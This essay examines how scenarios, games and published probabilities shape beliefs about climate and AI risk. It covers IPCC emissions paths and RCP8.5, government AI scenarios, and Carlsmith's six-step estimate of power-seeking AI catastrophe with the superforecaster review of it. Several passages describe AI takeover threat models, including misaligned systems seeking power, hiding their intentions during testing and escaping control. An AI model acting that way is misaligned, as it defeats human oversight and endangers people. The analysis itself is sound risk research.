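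Players have to accept the briefing before they can start. It may tell them that a company has already built an AI system that does the work of its best researchers. What they learn from the game depends on that condition, and they should remember this when they leave. Suppose a player thinks there is a 20% chance of the situation in the briefing, and a 30% chance that people would lose control of AI if it arose. She then puts the chance of losing control by this route at 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The game shows her how badly a government under pressure handles such a crisis, and she raises the 30% to 50%. Her estimate should now be 10%. But an afternoon of treating the situation as real may also make it seem more likely to arise. If the 20% drifts up to 40%, she will leave with an estimate of 20%, and half of that will come from the drift, which the game could not have given her evidence for.

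None of the three groups appears to have published a measurement of players' credences before and after a game, so nobody knows how often this happens. In the fullest public account, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. They describe patterns of play, such as how races between teams make the world less stable and how hard teams find it to keep agreements. They also believe the game helps players appreciate how complex and uncertain AI governance is. That may well be true, but facilitators see what players do and say during a game, not what they believe a month later.

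The freight workshops are the nearest substitute. Like AI games, they lasted hours, put informed people in groups and asked them to treat one future as real. Most of the experts' judgements changed by lunchtime. A typical AI game resembles the morning session more than the afternoon one, because each table plays through a single history. Players would get some of the benefit of a rival scenario by discussing their game with a table whose game had gone differently.

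Players can learn from how other people behave. If experienced officials, given a confusing crisis, repeatedly fail to consider that an AI system might be the cause, that is evidence about officials. But the odds assigned to dice rolls and the facilitator's rulings reflect only the facilitator's opinions, so a player who hears that a third of games end in disaster should ask how much of that third came from the rules. Players can also easily count the same opinion twice. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote AI 2027, so a person who has read the scenario and played the game has not consulted two independent sources.

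Dice would also make the missing experiment unusually easy to run. When players roll to see whether an AI system escapes, chance assigns their table to a game with an escape or one without. Immediately after the roll, facilitators could ask each player to estimate the probability of a real escape before 2035, then compare the two groups of tables. Because the roll contains no information about real AI systems, any reliable gap would be an error, as with the textbook author's placeholder. Facilitators would have to ask at that moment because the two groups would learn different things from the rest of the game. With perhaps a dozen players at a table, they would also need to pool dozens of games, about as many as Intelligence Rising ran in its first four years.

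## Official scenarios published without probabilities: emissions paths and government AI scenarios

Governments and international bodies tend not to give probabilities for the scenarios they publish, so readers usually can't tell how likely the publishers thought each one was. Climate researchers have argued about this choice for 25 years, and their scenarios have been around long enough to show what people do when nobody tells them how likely a scenario is.

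### Forty paths and no odds

Climate projections depend on how much greenhouse gas people will emit over the coming century, which in turn depends on population, incomes, technology and politics. In 2000 the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* set out 40 possible emissions paths without assigning a probability to any of them. Six modelling groups produced the paths from four storylines about how the world might develop. In the storyline called A1, globalisation continues, economies grow fast and population grows slowly. In A2, regions put their own security and identity first, and trade barriers slow the spread of technology.

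The IPCC also tried to stop readers from working out probabilities themselves. Its technical summary warned that the set of scenarios had no "best guess", that no single path could count as business as usual, and that readers could not infer the likelihood of an emissions level from the number of scenarios that reached it. The IPCC asked climate modellers to use at least six of the scenarios, taken from all four storylines. It acknowledged that people and interest groups who had seen drafts had opinions about which scenarios were probable, and hoped for an open discussion.

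But the IPCC had already made some judgements of likelihood by leaving out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios that it considered outliers. Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, note that the IPCC's report described its scenarios as "equally possible", which a reader could easily take to mean equally probable. They also doubted that all the scenarios were plausible. In several, income per person in some regions grew by more than 3% a year for a century, although historically no such growth had lasted even fifty years.

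### Can anyone give the odds?

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had urged the authors to include probabilities, and he made his disagreement public. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that policy analysts needed probabilities to judge how serious the projected impacts were. Without them, analysts would be "left to work out the implicit probability assignments for themselves" (quoted in Morgan 2010, *Some Thoughts on Uncertainties, Scenarios, and Thinking about the Future*).

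According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the new scenarios led to projected warming of 1.4–5.8°C over the century, compared with a previous maximum of 3.5°C. Some of the highest emissions came from combinations that looked less likely, such as fast growth in both income and population. His complaint was partly practical, since a planner deciding how high to build a sea wall couldn't tell whether 5.8°C had a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-thousand chance.

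Two of the scenarios' developers, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) summarises their argument that social systems differ fundamentally from natural ones. The amount of warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide has a true value, which evidence can narrow down, but emissions in 2080 depend on choices that nobody has made yet. Grubler and Nakicenovic also objected that experts who assign probabilities in a state of ignorance only hide the uncertainty. Schneider answered that natural scientists, too, often have to estimate probabilities for systems they can't measure.

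Human choices are especially hard to forecast because a forecast can change what people do. If a panel announced a 70% chance of very high emissions, alarmed governments might cut them, and the forecast would fail because people had believed it. The panel can still give probabilities if it states the conditions, for example by estimating the odds of high emissions if governments adopt no new climate policy. Van Vuuren and de Vries's group similarly took each storyline as given, drew random values for uncertain inputs such as income growth and oil resources, and ran an energy model 750 times. Without climate policy, emissions over the century ranged from about 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. This method gives probabilities within a storyline, but readers still have to judge how likely the storyline is.

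Another objection to giving the scenarios probabilities is mathematical. A scenario is a single line through a continuous space of possible futures, and any single line has a probability of zero. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a workshop background note from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, calls this the only strictly correct argument against assigning the probabilities, and says the scenarios' developers seem never to have made it. A range of futures can have a probability above zero. For example, the chance that the world will warm by exactly 2.8°C is zero, but the chance that it will warm by 2.5–3°C is not. So an author can't sensibly give odds for one exact path, but can for a band of similar paths. The same is true of a story about AI, since nobody expects every detail to come true.

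In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) were concerned that decision-makers tend to treat any probability distribution as a true indicator of what will happen, even if it only summarises a modelling exercise. They also thought decision-makers find expert probabilities most credible when these fit their own values and priorities. They proposed starting instead from a plan and asking under what conditions it would fail.

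In Morgan's example of this approach, a port operator is about to build piers two metres above the water. The operator cares little whether experts' best estimate of sea-level rise is 0.3 or 0.5 metres, but much more whether several experts see a greater than 5% chance that the sea will make the piers useless. Suppose that higher piers would cost an extra $2 million and that losing the piers would cost $40 million. Higher piers are then worth building if the chance of losing the low ones is above 2/40, or 5%. The operator doesn't need a full set of probabilities but does need an opinion on whether the chance is above 5%, so this approach reduces the need for probabilities without removing it.

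### Do detailed storylines narrow people's sense of what can happen?

Both sides of this dispute assumed that scenarios without probabilities at least remind people how uncertain the future is. Morgan, an engineer, and his colleague David Keith challenged that assumption in 2008. In Morgan's summary, detailed storylines often make people overconfident and lead them to underestimate the range of possible outcomes. Each added detail makes a story seem more probable, as with the invasion of Poland, and makes it harder to imagine other routes to the same outcome. Someone who has read a long account of how trade barriers and slow innovation lead to high emissions may overlook that rapid growth and cheap coal could also lead to them.

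Their evidence came mostly from research on judgement in general, not from tests on people who use climate scenarios, and the planning experiments gave conflicting results. Morgan also observed that almost nobody used most of the detail in the 2000 storylines, because climate modellers needed only the emissions. The storylines probably had little chance to bias the modellers. The risk of bias is greater for people who read the stories themselves, as most readers of AI scenarios do.

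As a remedy, Morgan and Keith proposed replacing a few detailed stories with two lists, one of everything that could make a quantity high and one of everything that could make it low. Morgan's student Vanessa Schweizer tried this for American electricity demand in 2050. She assumed that the economy would grow by 3.3% a year in the high case and 1.8% in the low case, which over 40 years would multiply its size by about 3.7 and 2.0. She then considered how much electricity each dollar of output would need, and made rough estimates for uses such as electric cars, air conditioning and desalination. This gave her an upper and a lower bound, without a story that could make either seem natural. Readers still have to judge how likely the bounds are, but they can see what would have to happen for demand to reach them.

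### What users did with the silence

Schneider's prediction came true quickly. The IPCC's authors had refused to provide probabilities because they thought no method was widely enough accepted, but readers had two sets within a year. In 2001 the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper needed probabilities to calculate a range of future warming, so they treated the scenarios as equally likely and got a 90% range of 1.7–4.9°C. John Reilly and colleagues made their own estimates and got 1.1–4.5°C.

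Others treated one scenario as the expected path. Schenk and Lensink cite a writer who took A1FI, a path with very heavy use of fossil fuels, as business as usual. The scenario developers were also inconsistent, as some of them described the B2 storyline as "dynamics-as-usual" in separate papers. According to the 2013 workshop note, many people who use official projections drop or ignore the cautionary language and treat the numbers as a prediction.

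When asked, experts do not rate emissions scenarios as equally likely. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, had experts compare pairs of emissions ranges for 2100 and derived probabilities from their answers. The experts disagreed widely, but they gave the extreme ranges lower probabilities than the middle ones. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the emissions behind the standard scenarios with those from probabilistic simulations, and suggests that the highest path is unlikely in the second half of the century.

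In these examples, researchers supplied odds where official scenarios gave none. The examples don't show how much members of the public change their beliefs after reading a scenario without probabilities. Wigley and Raper may have adopted equal odds without believing them, only because their calculation needed some input. But their readers saw a 90% range, which looks like a finding about the climate even though it depended on how many scenarios a committee happened to write.

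### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In 2011 researchers published four paths called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere would trap in 2100. On the highest path, RCP8.5, yearly carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use grows fivefold by the end of the century. RCP8.5's developers chose it to represent the high end of the published scenarios without climate policy, around the 90th percentile (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026, *On the death of RCP8.5*).

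About nine in ten comparable published scenarios had lower emissions than RCP8.5. That is a share of scenarios, not the probability that actual emissions will be lower. Yet RCP8.5 became widely known as the "business as usual" scenario, the future the world would get if it did nothing about climate change. Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

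But some of the confusion started with the developers of RCP8.5, whose own paper calls it "a relatively conservative business as usual case" with low incomes, a high population and high energy demand (quoted in Kummer 2015). The design of the set probably contributed too. The three lower paths all implied some limit on emissions, so RCP8.5 was the only candidate for readers who wanted to know what would happen without climate policy. *Human Choice, Warming, & Emissions*, from the regional American climate service CIRC, shows how this looked to the public. It contrasts cutting emissions with staying on "our high greenhouse gas path by keeping things business as usual", and says that CIRC tends to use just two of the four RCPs.

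Hausfather and colleagues estimate that under current policies the world will warm by about 2.8°C by 2100. That is 1.7°C less than in RCP8.5, but only 0.7°C less than the average of the older scenarios without climate policy, which is about 3.5°C. Anyone who took the worst case as the expected case because of the label would therefore overestimate the progress so far from policy and cheaper technology by a factor of more than two.

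Criticism of RCP8.5 began in 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to produce its emissions. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and asked the IPCC to attach probabilities to its scenarios. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year by showing that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the scenario's. But high and moderate paths differ much less in their first fifteen years than by 2100, so the match was weak evidence about emissions at the end of the century.

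A better defence is that planners need a worst case, whether or not it is likely. The IPCC took this position in 2022. Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5* quotes its conclusion that such scenarios are useful for exploring high-end risks but "should therefore not be presented" as typical business-as-usual projections. In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) opposed the request for probabilities because a single set of best estimates could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty, but they agreed that the IPCC should indicate that RCP8.5 is not among the most likely scenarios. Both sides therefore accepted at least a rough ranking, and saying so in 2011 might have prevented much of the confusion.

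### The newest set

Climate modellers have dropped the highest emissions path. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the scenarios that will feed the next IPCC assessment. They judge that emissions as high as those of RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions trends. The bne IntelliNews article *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026) reports that projected warming by 2100 in the highest scenario has fallen from 4.6°C to 3.3°C, and that banks and insurers had been using the old path as their stress test.

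President Trump responded to the change by writing that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) explains that the IPCC had made no such admission and does not develop or control the scenarios. An Australian newspaper nevertheless claimed that scientists had scrapped "apocalyptic forecasts". A year earlier, a White House executive order had listed government agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. The Week's *The worst-case climate scenario just got better* still introduced RCP8.5 as the "business-as-usual" model.

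Publishing the emissions path RCP8.5 without a probability did not stop politicians from holding it up as a failed prediction. The criticism had some basis, since many scientists had presented the path as the expected future, and readers had good reason to believe them.

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues again decline to give probabilities, because the necessary methods depend on subjective judgements that many researchers don't share. But they give more information about likelihood than the 2000 report did. They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", which is a loose claim about probability. They designed the top scenario to be "as high as plausible" and the bottom one to be as low as plausible, and they expect people to consider both less likely than those in between. Readers therefore have less reason than in 2000 to treat all the scenarios as equally likely.

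Researchers disagree even about which scenarios are plausible. In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, Pielke (2026) compares scenarios with recent emissions and near-term projections, and finds that none of the plausible ones has median warming above 3°C. By his test, the new top scenario, at 3.3°C, is too high to be plausible.

The new set also has precise odds for warming on a given path but none for the paths themselves. For the medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues calculate a 2% chance of 4°C or more by 2100, from 841 runs of a simple climate model. That 2% covers only how the climate responds to the medium path's emissions, so a reader who takes it as the overall chance is in effect assuming that the medium path is certain. If a reader instead gives the high path a 20% chance and the medium path 80%, and the high path carries a 10% chance of reaching 4°C, the overall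 chance is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, nearly twice the published figure.

### Government scenarios for AI

Governments writing about AI have largely followed the climate tradition of publishing scenarios without probabilities. In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, the UK Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which describes five ways AI might have developed by 2030. In one, AI disrupts the workforce, and in another it disappoints the people who expected most from it. The report presents the scenarios as aids for thinking about policy, not as predictions, and gives them no probabilities. The government then used it as an annex to its main discussion paper for the summit.

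The same report treated the most serious risk differently. It said that the evidence was not strong enough to rule out an existential threat from future AI, and added that many experts considered one very unlikely. "Cannot rule out" fits a probability of one in a million as well as one in five, so readers learn how likely the threat is mainly from the statement about experts, which is also the easier half to leave out of a headline.

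The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* in early 2026. It sets out four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The authors considered all four plausible and did not say which was most likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote with the backing of about 30 countries, presented the same four scenarios to a wider audience of policymakers.

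Climate modellers feed emissions paths into physical models, but policymakers read the AI scenarios and form an impression, so the number of scenarios and how the authors divide them may matter a great deal. A reader who gives the OECD's four scenarios equal probability puts 25% on acceleration and 50% on a stall or slowdown. If the authors had split "continues" into two scenarios, the same reader would have put 20% on acceleration without learning anything about AI. AI has advanced quickly since the report came out, which makes a stall or slowdown by 2030 less likely than it was, but the report has no probabilities to update.

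An official probability would have its own drawbacks. Readers would anchor on it, and might give it more weight than the evidence deserved because a government published it. It could also stay in use after the evidence no longer supported it, as the label on RCP8.5 did. These drawbacks are greatest when the authors have no real opinion, because the number would then be an official placeholder.

When the authors have an opinion about how likely each scenario is, omitting probabilities can mislead readers more than publishing them would. Suppose the authors privately give acceleration a 10% chance. A reader who infers 25% because there are four scenarios would have inferred the same if the authors had thought 1% or 60%, so the 25% contains no information about AI. A published 10% would at least report the authors' judgement. The authors could avoid much of this problem without giving an exact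 figure, by saying that they consider the fastest scenario the least likely of the four and explaining what evidence would change their minds.

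## Carlsmith's six-step estimate: numbers multiplied in a risk report

The British and OECD reports left readers to guess how likely each AI scenario was. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), instead broke one kind of AI disaster into six steps, gave each step a probability and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%.

### The six steps

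*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do if they gained power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He calls a system misaligned if faults in its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

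Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, and all the steps have to happen by 2070. The last two columns are recalculated from Carlsmith's figures.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final total if only this step were ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 5.8% |
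| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 6.4% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

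Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not revise the individual steps.

Carlsmith calls his figures unstable and subjective, asks readers to hold them "very lightly", and says he hasn't worded the steps precisely enough for real forecasting. He also points out that most of his friends and colleagues already worry about AI. He gives numbers anyway because he thinks they communicate his guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier for people to disagree with him productively. Like the blogger's 30%, they are guesses, though loose ones, so readers have some reason to move their own estimates towards them.

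Carlsmith's multiplication is correct, but his estimates are slightly inconsistent. In an appendix, he compresses the argument into three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Any future that passes through all six steps also passes through these three, so the three-step total should be at least as high as the six-step total of 5.1%. The gap is small compared with his uncertainty, and it disappears when he rounds both totals to 5%.

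### How much the total can move

Raising one step by ten points raises the total by about a point at most. Raising all six (with the last stopping at 100%) gives 12.7%, about two and a half times the original. Lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say whether their credence in step 3 is 40% or 50%, so the difference between a total of 5% and one of 10% doesn't mean much. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

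Some forecasters include that uncertainty in the calculation. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates multiplies a chain of conditional probabilities, lets each vary widely, and gets a best estimate of about 1.6%. He argues that averages mislead in such cases. For example, suppose a disaster needs two steps, and each step's true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, so the overall chance is 25%. But the product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so the true risk is below 10% in three cases out of four. Someone making a single decision without knowing which case is real should still use 25%. It is consistent with that figure to say that we probably live in a low-risk world, but readers will find that statement more reassuring.

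### Why a long chain can give too low an answer

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky named the suspected error the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his diagnosis: at the later hurdles Silver was probably still imagining the candidate of 2015, when he should have imagined one who had already cleared the earlier hurdles. (One surprising win can't prove that 1.6% was wrong, but it was reason to check the method.)

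Estimating each step's probability without assuming the earlier steps have happened can change the total a great deal. Suppose there is an even chance that AI developers will turn out to be careless. If they are careless, each of three steps towards a disaster has a 90% chance, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance at the outset, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%. If the first step happens, that is strong evidence that the developers are careless, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%. If the second also happens, the chance of the third rises to 89%. With six steps, the same mistake gives 1.6% instead of 26.6%.

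Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, objected in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, so the number of steps largely decides the answer. At 50% per step, six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Soares's own figures for the three-step version multiply to 77%. For the six-step version he quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He had predicted that the six-step version would come out lower, even for someone on guard against this effect.

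Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. His probabilities are conditional, and he warned that people may fail to imagine the earlier steps as true and may avoid very high numbers. He replied to Soares that multiplying is right when an event requires many things to go wrong, as it is for a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He also thought that an AI disaster has at least three separate parts, in which the technology arrives, alignment proves hard, and people fail to cope. He conceded some ground on step 5, and was considering a higher probability because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage may be unable to stop the rest. Raising that step alone from 40% to 65% would bring the total to 8.3%.

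The three-step version also gives about 5%, but this doesn't settle the argument, because Carlsmith chose its numbers after getting used to the six steps and tried to keep the two versions consistent.

Experiments support the mechanism, though they tested it on simpler problems. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues told people about two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue, the other the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight were red and four were blue. The chance that the chips came from the mostly red bag is then about 97%, but people typically said 70% to 80%. People who adjust this little after seeing 12 chips will probably also adjust too little when they imagine that step 4 has happened. Later experiments found that people overreact to weak evidence, so the error can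 go the other way when an early step is only weak evidence about the later ones.

None of this contradicts Bar-Hillel's result with the seven red marbles, because her participants judged the whole run at once. People who write down a number for each step and multiply avoid that mistake, but multiplying compounds any errors in their numbers.

### Why a list of routes pushes the other way

A report that lists ways for a disaster to happen can raise readers' estimates. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events. Each description has a certain support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

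support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

A general description tends to have less support than its parts have together. Suppose "natural causes" of death has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" a support of 4, so the judged probability of a natural death is 60%. If somebody names heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and these have supports of 3, 2 and 4, their total is 9. The judged probability rises to 9/13, or 69%, though only the wording has changed. Psychologists call this unpacking.

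Tversky and Koehler found this pattern among Stanford students. On average, the students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When the researchers asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average estimates were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

An earlier experiment shows how much people underestimate possibilities that aren't listed. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a final branch for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram gave that branch about 8%. Another group saw a diagram without several major causes, such as the ignition system. They should have given the last branch about 47% to cover the missing causes, but they gave it 14%. Car mechanics also failed to notice much of what was missing.

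Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a category into unusual examples, such as rare diseases, could lower its judged probability rather than raise it, presumably because those examples draw attention away from the common ones. So a scenario that describes only far-fetched routes to an AI takeover may reassure people.

Carlsmith's report describes many ways for things to go wrong within its six steps. For example, AI systems may hide their intentions during testing, rivals may deploy them for fear of falling behind, and people may ignore early accidents. Support theory predicts that such lists make each step seem more likely to readers. Multiplying the six steps then lowers the total if readers don't adjust each step's probability enough for the earlier steps being true. The two errors could roughly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

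Soares's remedy was to estimate survival by multiplying a chain of probabilities too. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5% and the risk of disaster is 77.5%. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three, and he was right about the example. But a reader who works through both chains and finds that the chances of disaster and survival add up to far less than 100% knows that at least one chain leaves out a lot.

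### What the superforecasters thought

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, $231,000 to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the report and give their own probabilities for its steps. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered separately. They then discussed the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could revise their answers until May 2023. The superforecasters' figures are medians.

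| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Great damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

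The forecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the rest. Most of the disagreement is about whether people would contain dangerous systems after the first serious accidents. Carlsmith said the review changed his view only somewhat. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, and he thought the last step was largely an ethical question, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters.

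The review also gives some evidence about the multiple-stage fallacy, because the superforecasters gave an overall probability as well as the six steps. For 12 of the 21, the overall figure is the product of the steps, apart from rounding. Three gave a clearly higher figure. One of them had steps that multiply to 0.4% but put the overall risk at 15%, and another had steps that multiply to less than 0.01% but said 5%. Only one gave a clearly lower figure, 12% when the steps multiply to 16%. Most of the superforecasters therefore stayed with the product, and those who departed from it mostly went higher, as Soares would expect.

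### Could the printed figures have steered them?

Before the superforecasters answered the questions, they read a report containing Carlsmith's own answers. Earlier reviewers had also read the report before giving their probabilities, following the instructions in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. One of them gave exactly Carlsmith's figures for steps 2, 3 and 4. He may have anchored on those figures, or he may have agreed with the arguments and seen no reason to change the numbers.

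The superforecasters' answers limit how far Carlsmith's numbers can have pulled them. Their final median for step 5 was 5%, against his 40%, so even if the median forecaster started at 0%, they moved at most an eighth of the way to his estimate. The doctors who judged the chance of a pulmonary embolism moved about a third of the way. For the overall probability, the first-round median was 0.3%, against his 5%, so the median forecaster moved at most 6% of the way.

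This reasoning measures the pull in percentage points, which may be the wrong scale for small probabilities. If a forecaster says 0.3% instead of 0.05%, the estimate has moved only a quarter of a point but is six times as high. Small shifts in the steps also compound. The superforecasters' final figures multiply to 0.2%. If each figure moved a tenth of the way towards Carlsmith's, no step would change by more than six points, but the total would double to about 0.4%.

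The six-step structure probably influenced the reviewers more than the numbers did. Their overall estimates differed widely from Carlsmith's, ranging from almost zero to 15% or more, yet most reached them by multiplying probabilities for the steps he had chosen. The report's arguments also changed some minds. Ben Garfinkel, whose overall estimate was only 0.4%, wrote in his review that the discussion of why people might use systems they knew to be misaligned had shifted his views more than any other section.

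No comparison group read the report without its probabilities. One would have been easy to add, but with 21 people and answers this scattered, the experiment would have detected only a very large effect.

### Should governments use such numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should disregard estimates of this kind. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in history closely resembles human extinction by AI. The second is to use a reliable theory, such as the physics that helps predict asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust because of a good record on other questions.

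Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't show skill at estimating very small risks. A forecaster who knew the true probability of every event but never went below 1% would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that someone who gave the true probabilities was better, because the two would differ so rarely and by so little. They also warn that published medians will anchor later forecasters, so estimates may converge without any new evidence. And they doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic.

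By their standard, Carlsmith's chain looks more like a theory than it is. The multiplication is exact, but each input is a judgement, so the product is no better supported than those judgements.

In his 2024 post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends stating probabilities for events that happen only once. He argues that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and that people acting on an estimate need to know which. In his view, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows, so a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads. He adds that people who want to know how much thought went into a number can ask. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about elections, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a tentative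 opinion.

Someone who sees a probability in a headline can't ask what it means as easily as someone who hears it in conversation. Alexander's essay, for example, puts the chance of people reaching Mars before 2050 at 45% in a sample sentence, 5% in an imagined expert's words and 66% in a joke about his own beliefs. The same joke gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. Some readers will take the 20% as his real estimate and others as a placeholder like the Mars figures.

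Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that it is legitimate in principle to give a probability to a unique event. They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of numbers that nobody can justify to the people who lose by it. That is a good reason not to base a law on Carlsmith's 5%, but a weaker reason to avoid numbers altogether, because a government that leaves AI unrestricted is also acting on a judgement about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a claim about probability, without a number, when they say that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk.

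By 2026 the dispute also covers forecasts made by software. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a system that took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance of US respiratory infections halving by 2040. The system justified the figure with a "conjunctive chain of requirements", the form of reasoning that Soares distrusts. Such systems can build a good record on questions that resolve within months. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies, because even if software produces a hundred million forecasts, checking them would require as many outcomes.

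Companies now sell AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks, so Carlsmith's first two steps look much more likely than they did in 2021. If a reader treats both as certain and keeps his other figures, the total rises from 5.1% to 9.9%. The same change raises the superforecasters' final estimate from 0.2% to only 0.3%. The later steps should change too, since an earlier arrival leaves less time to solve alignment, but the two sides would still differ by a factor of more than thirty on the risk once powerful systems exist. A policy worth adopting at a risk of 0.3% is justified whichever side is right, but the case for a policy worth adopting only above 5% depends almost entirely on steps 4, 5 and 6. Its supporters should argue for those steps and leave the total out.

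## Surveys and experiments on AI risk: what numbers and texts did to answers

Carlsmith's reviewers had a long argument to read and plenty of time to think, while most people who answer a survey about AI risk have a text box and perhaps half a minute. Many of them have never put a probability on human extinction before. Researchers use such answers as the baseline for measuring how an argument, talk or scenario changes people's beliefs, so it matters how firm those answers are.

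### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was then 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

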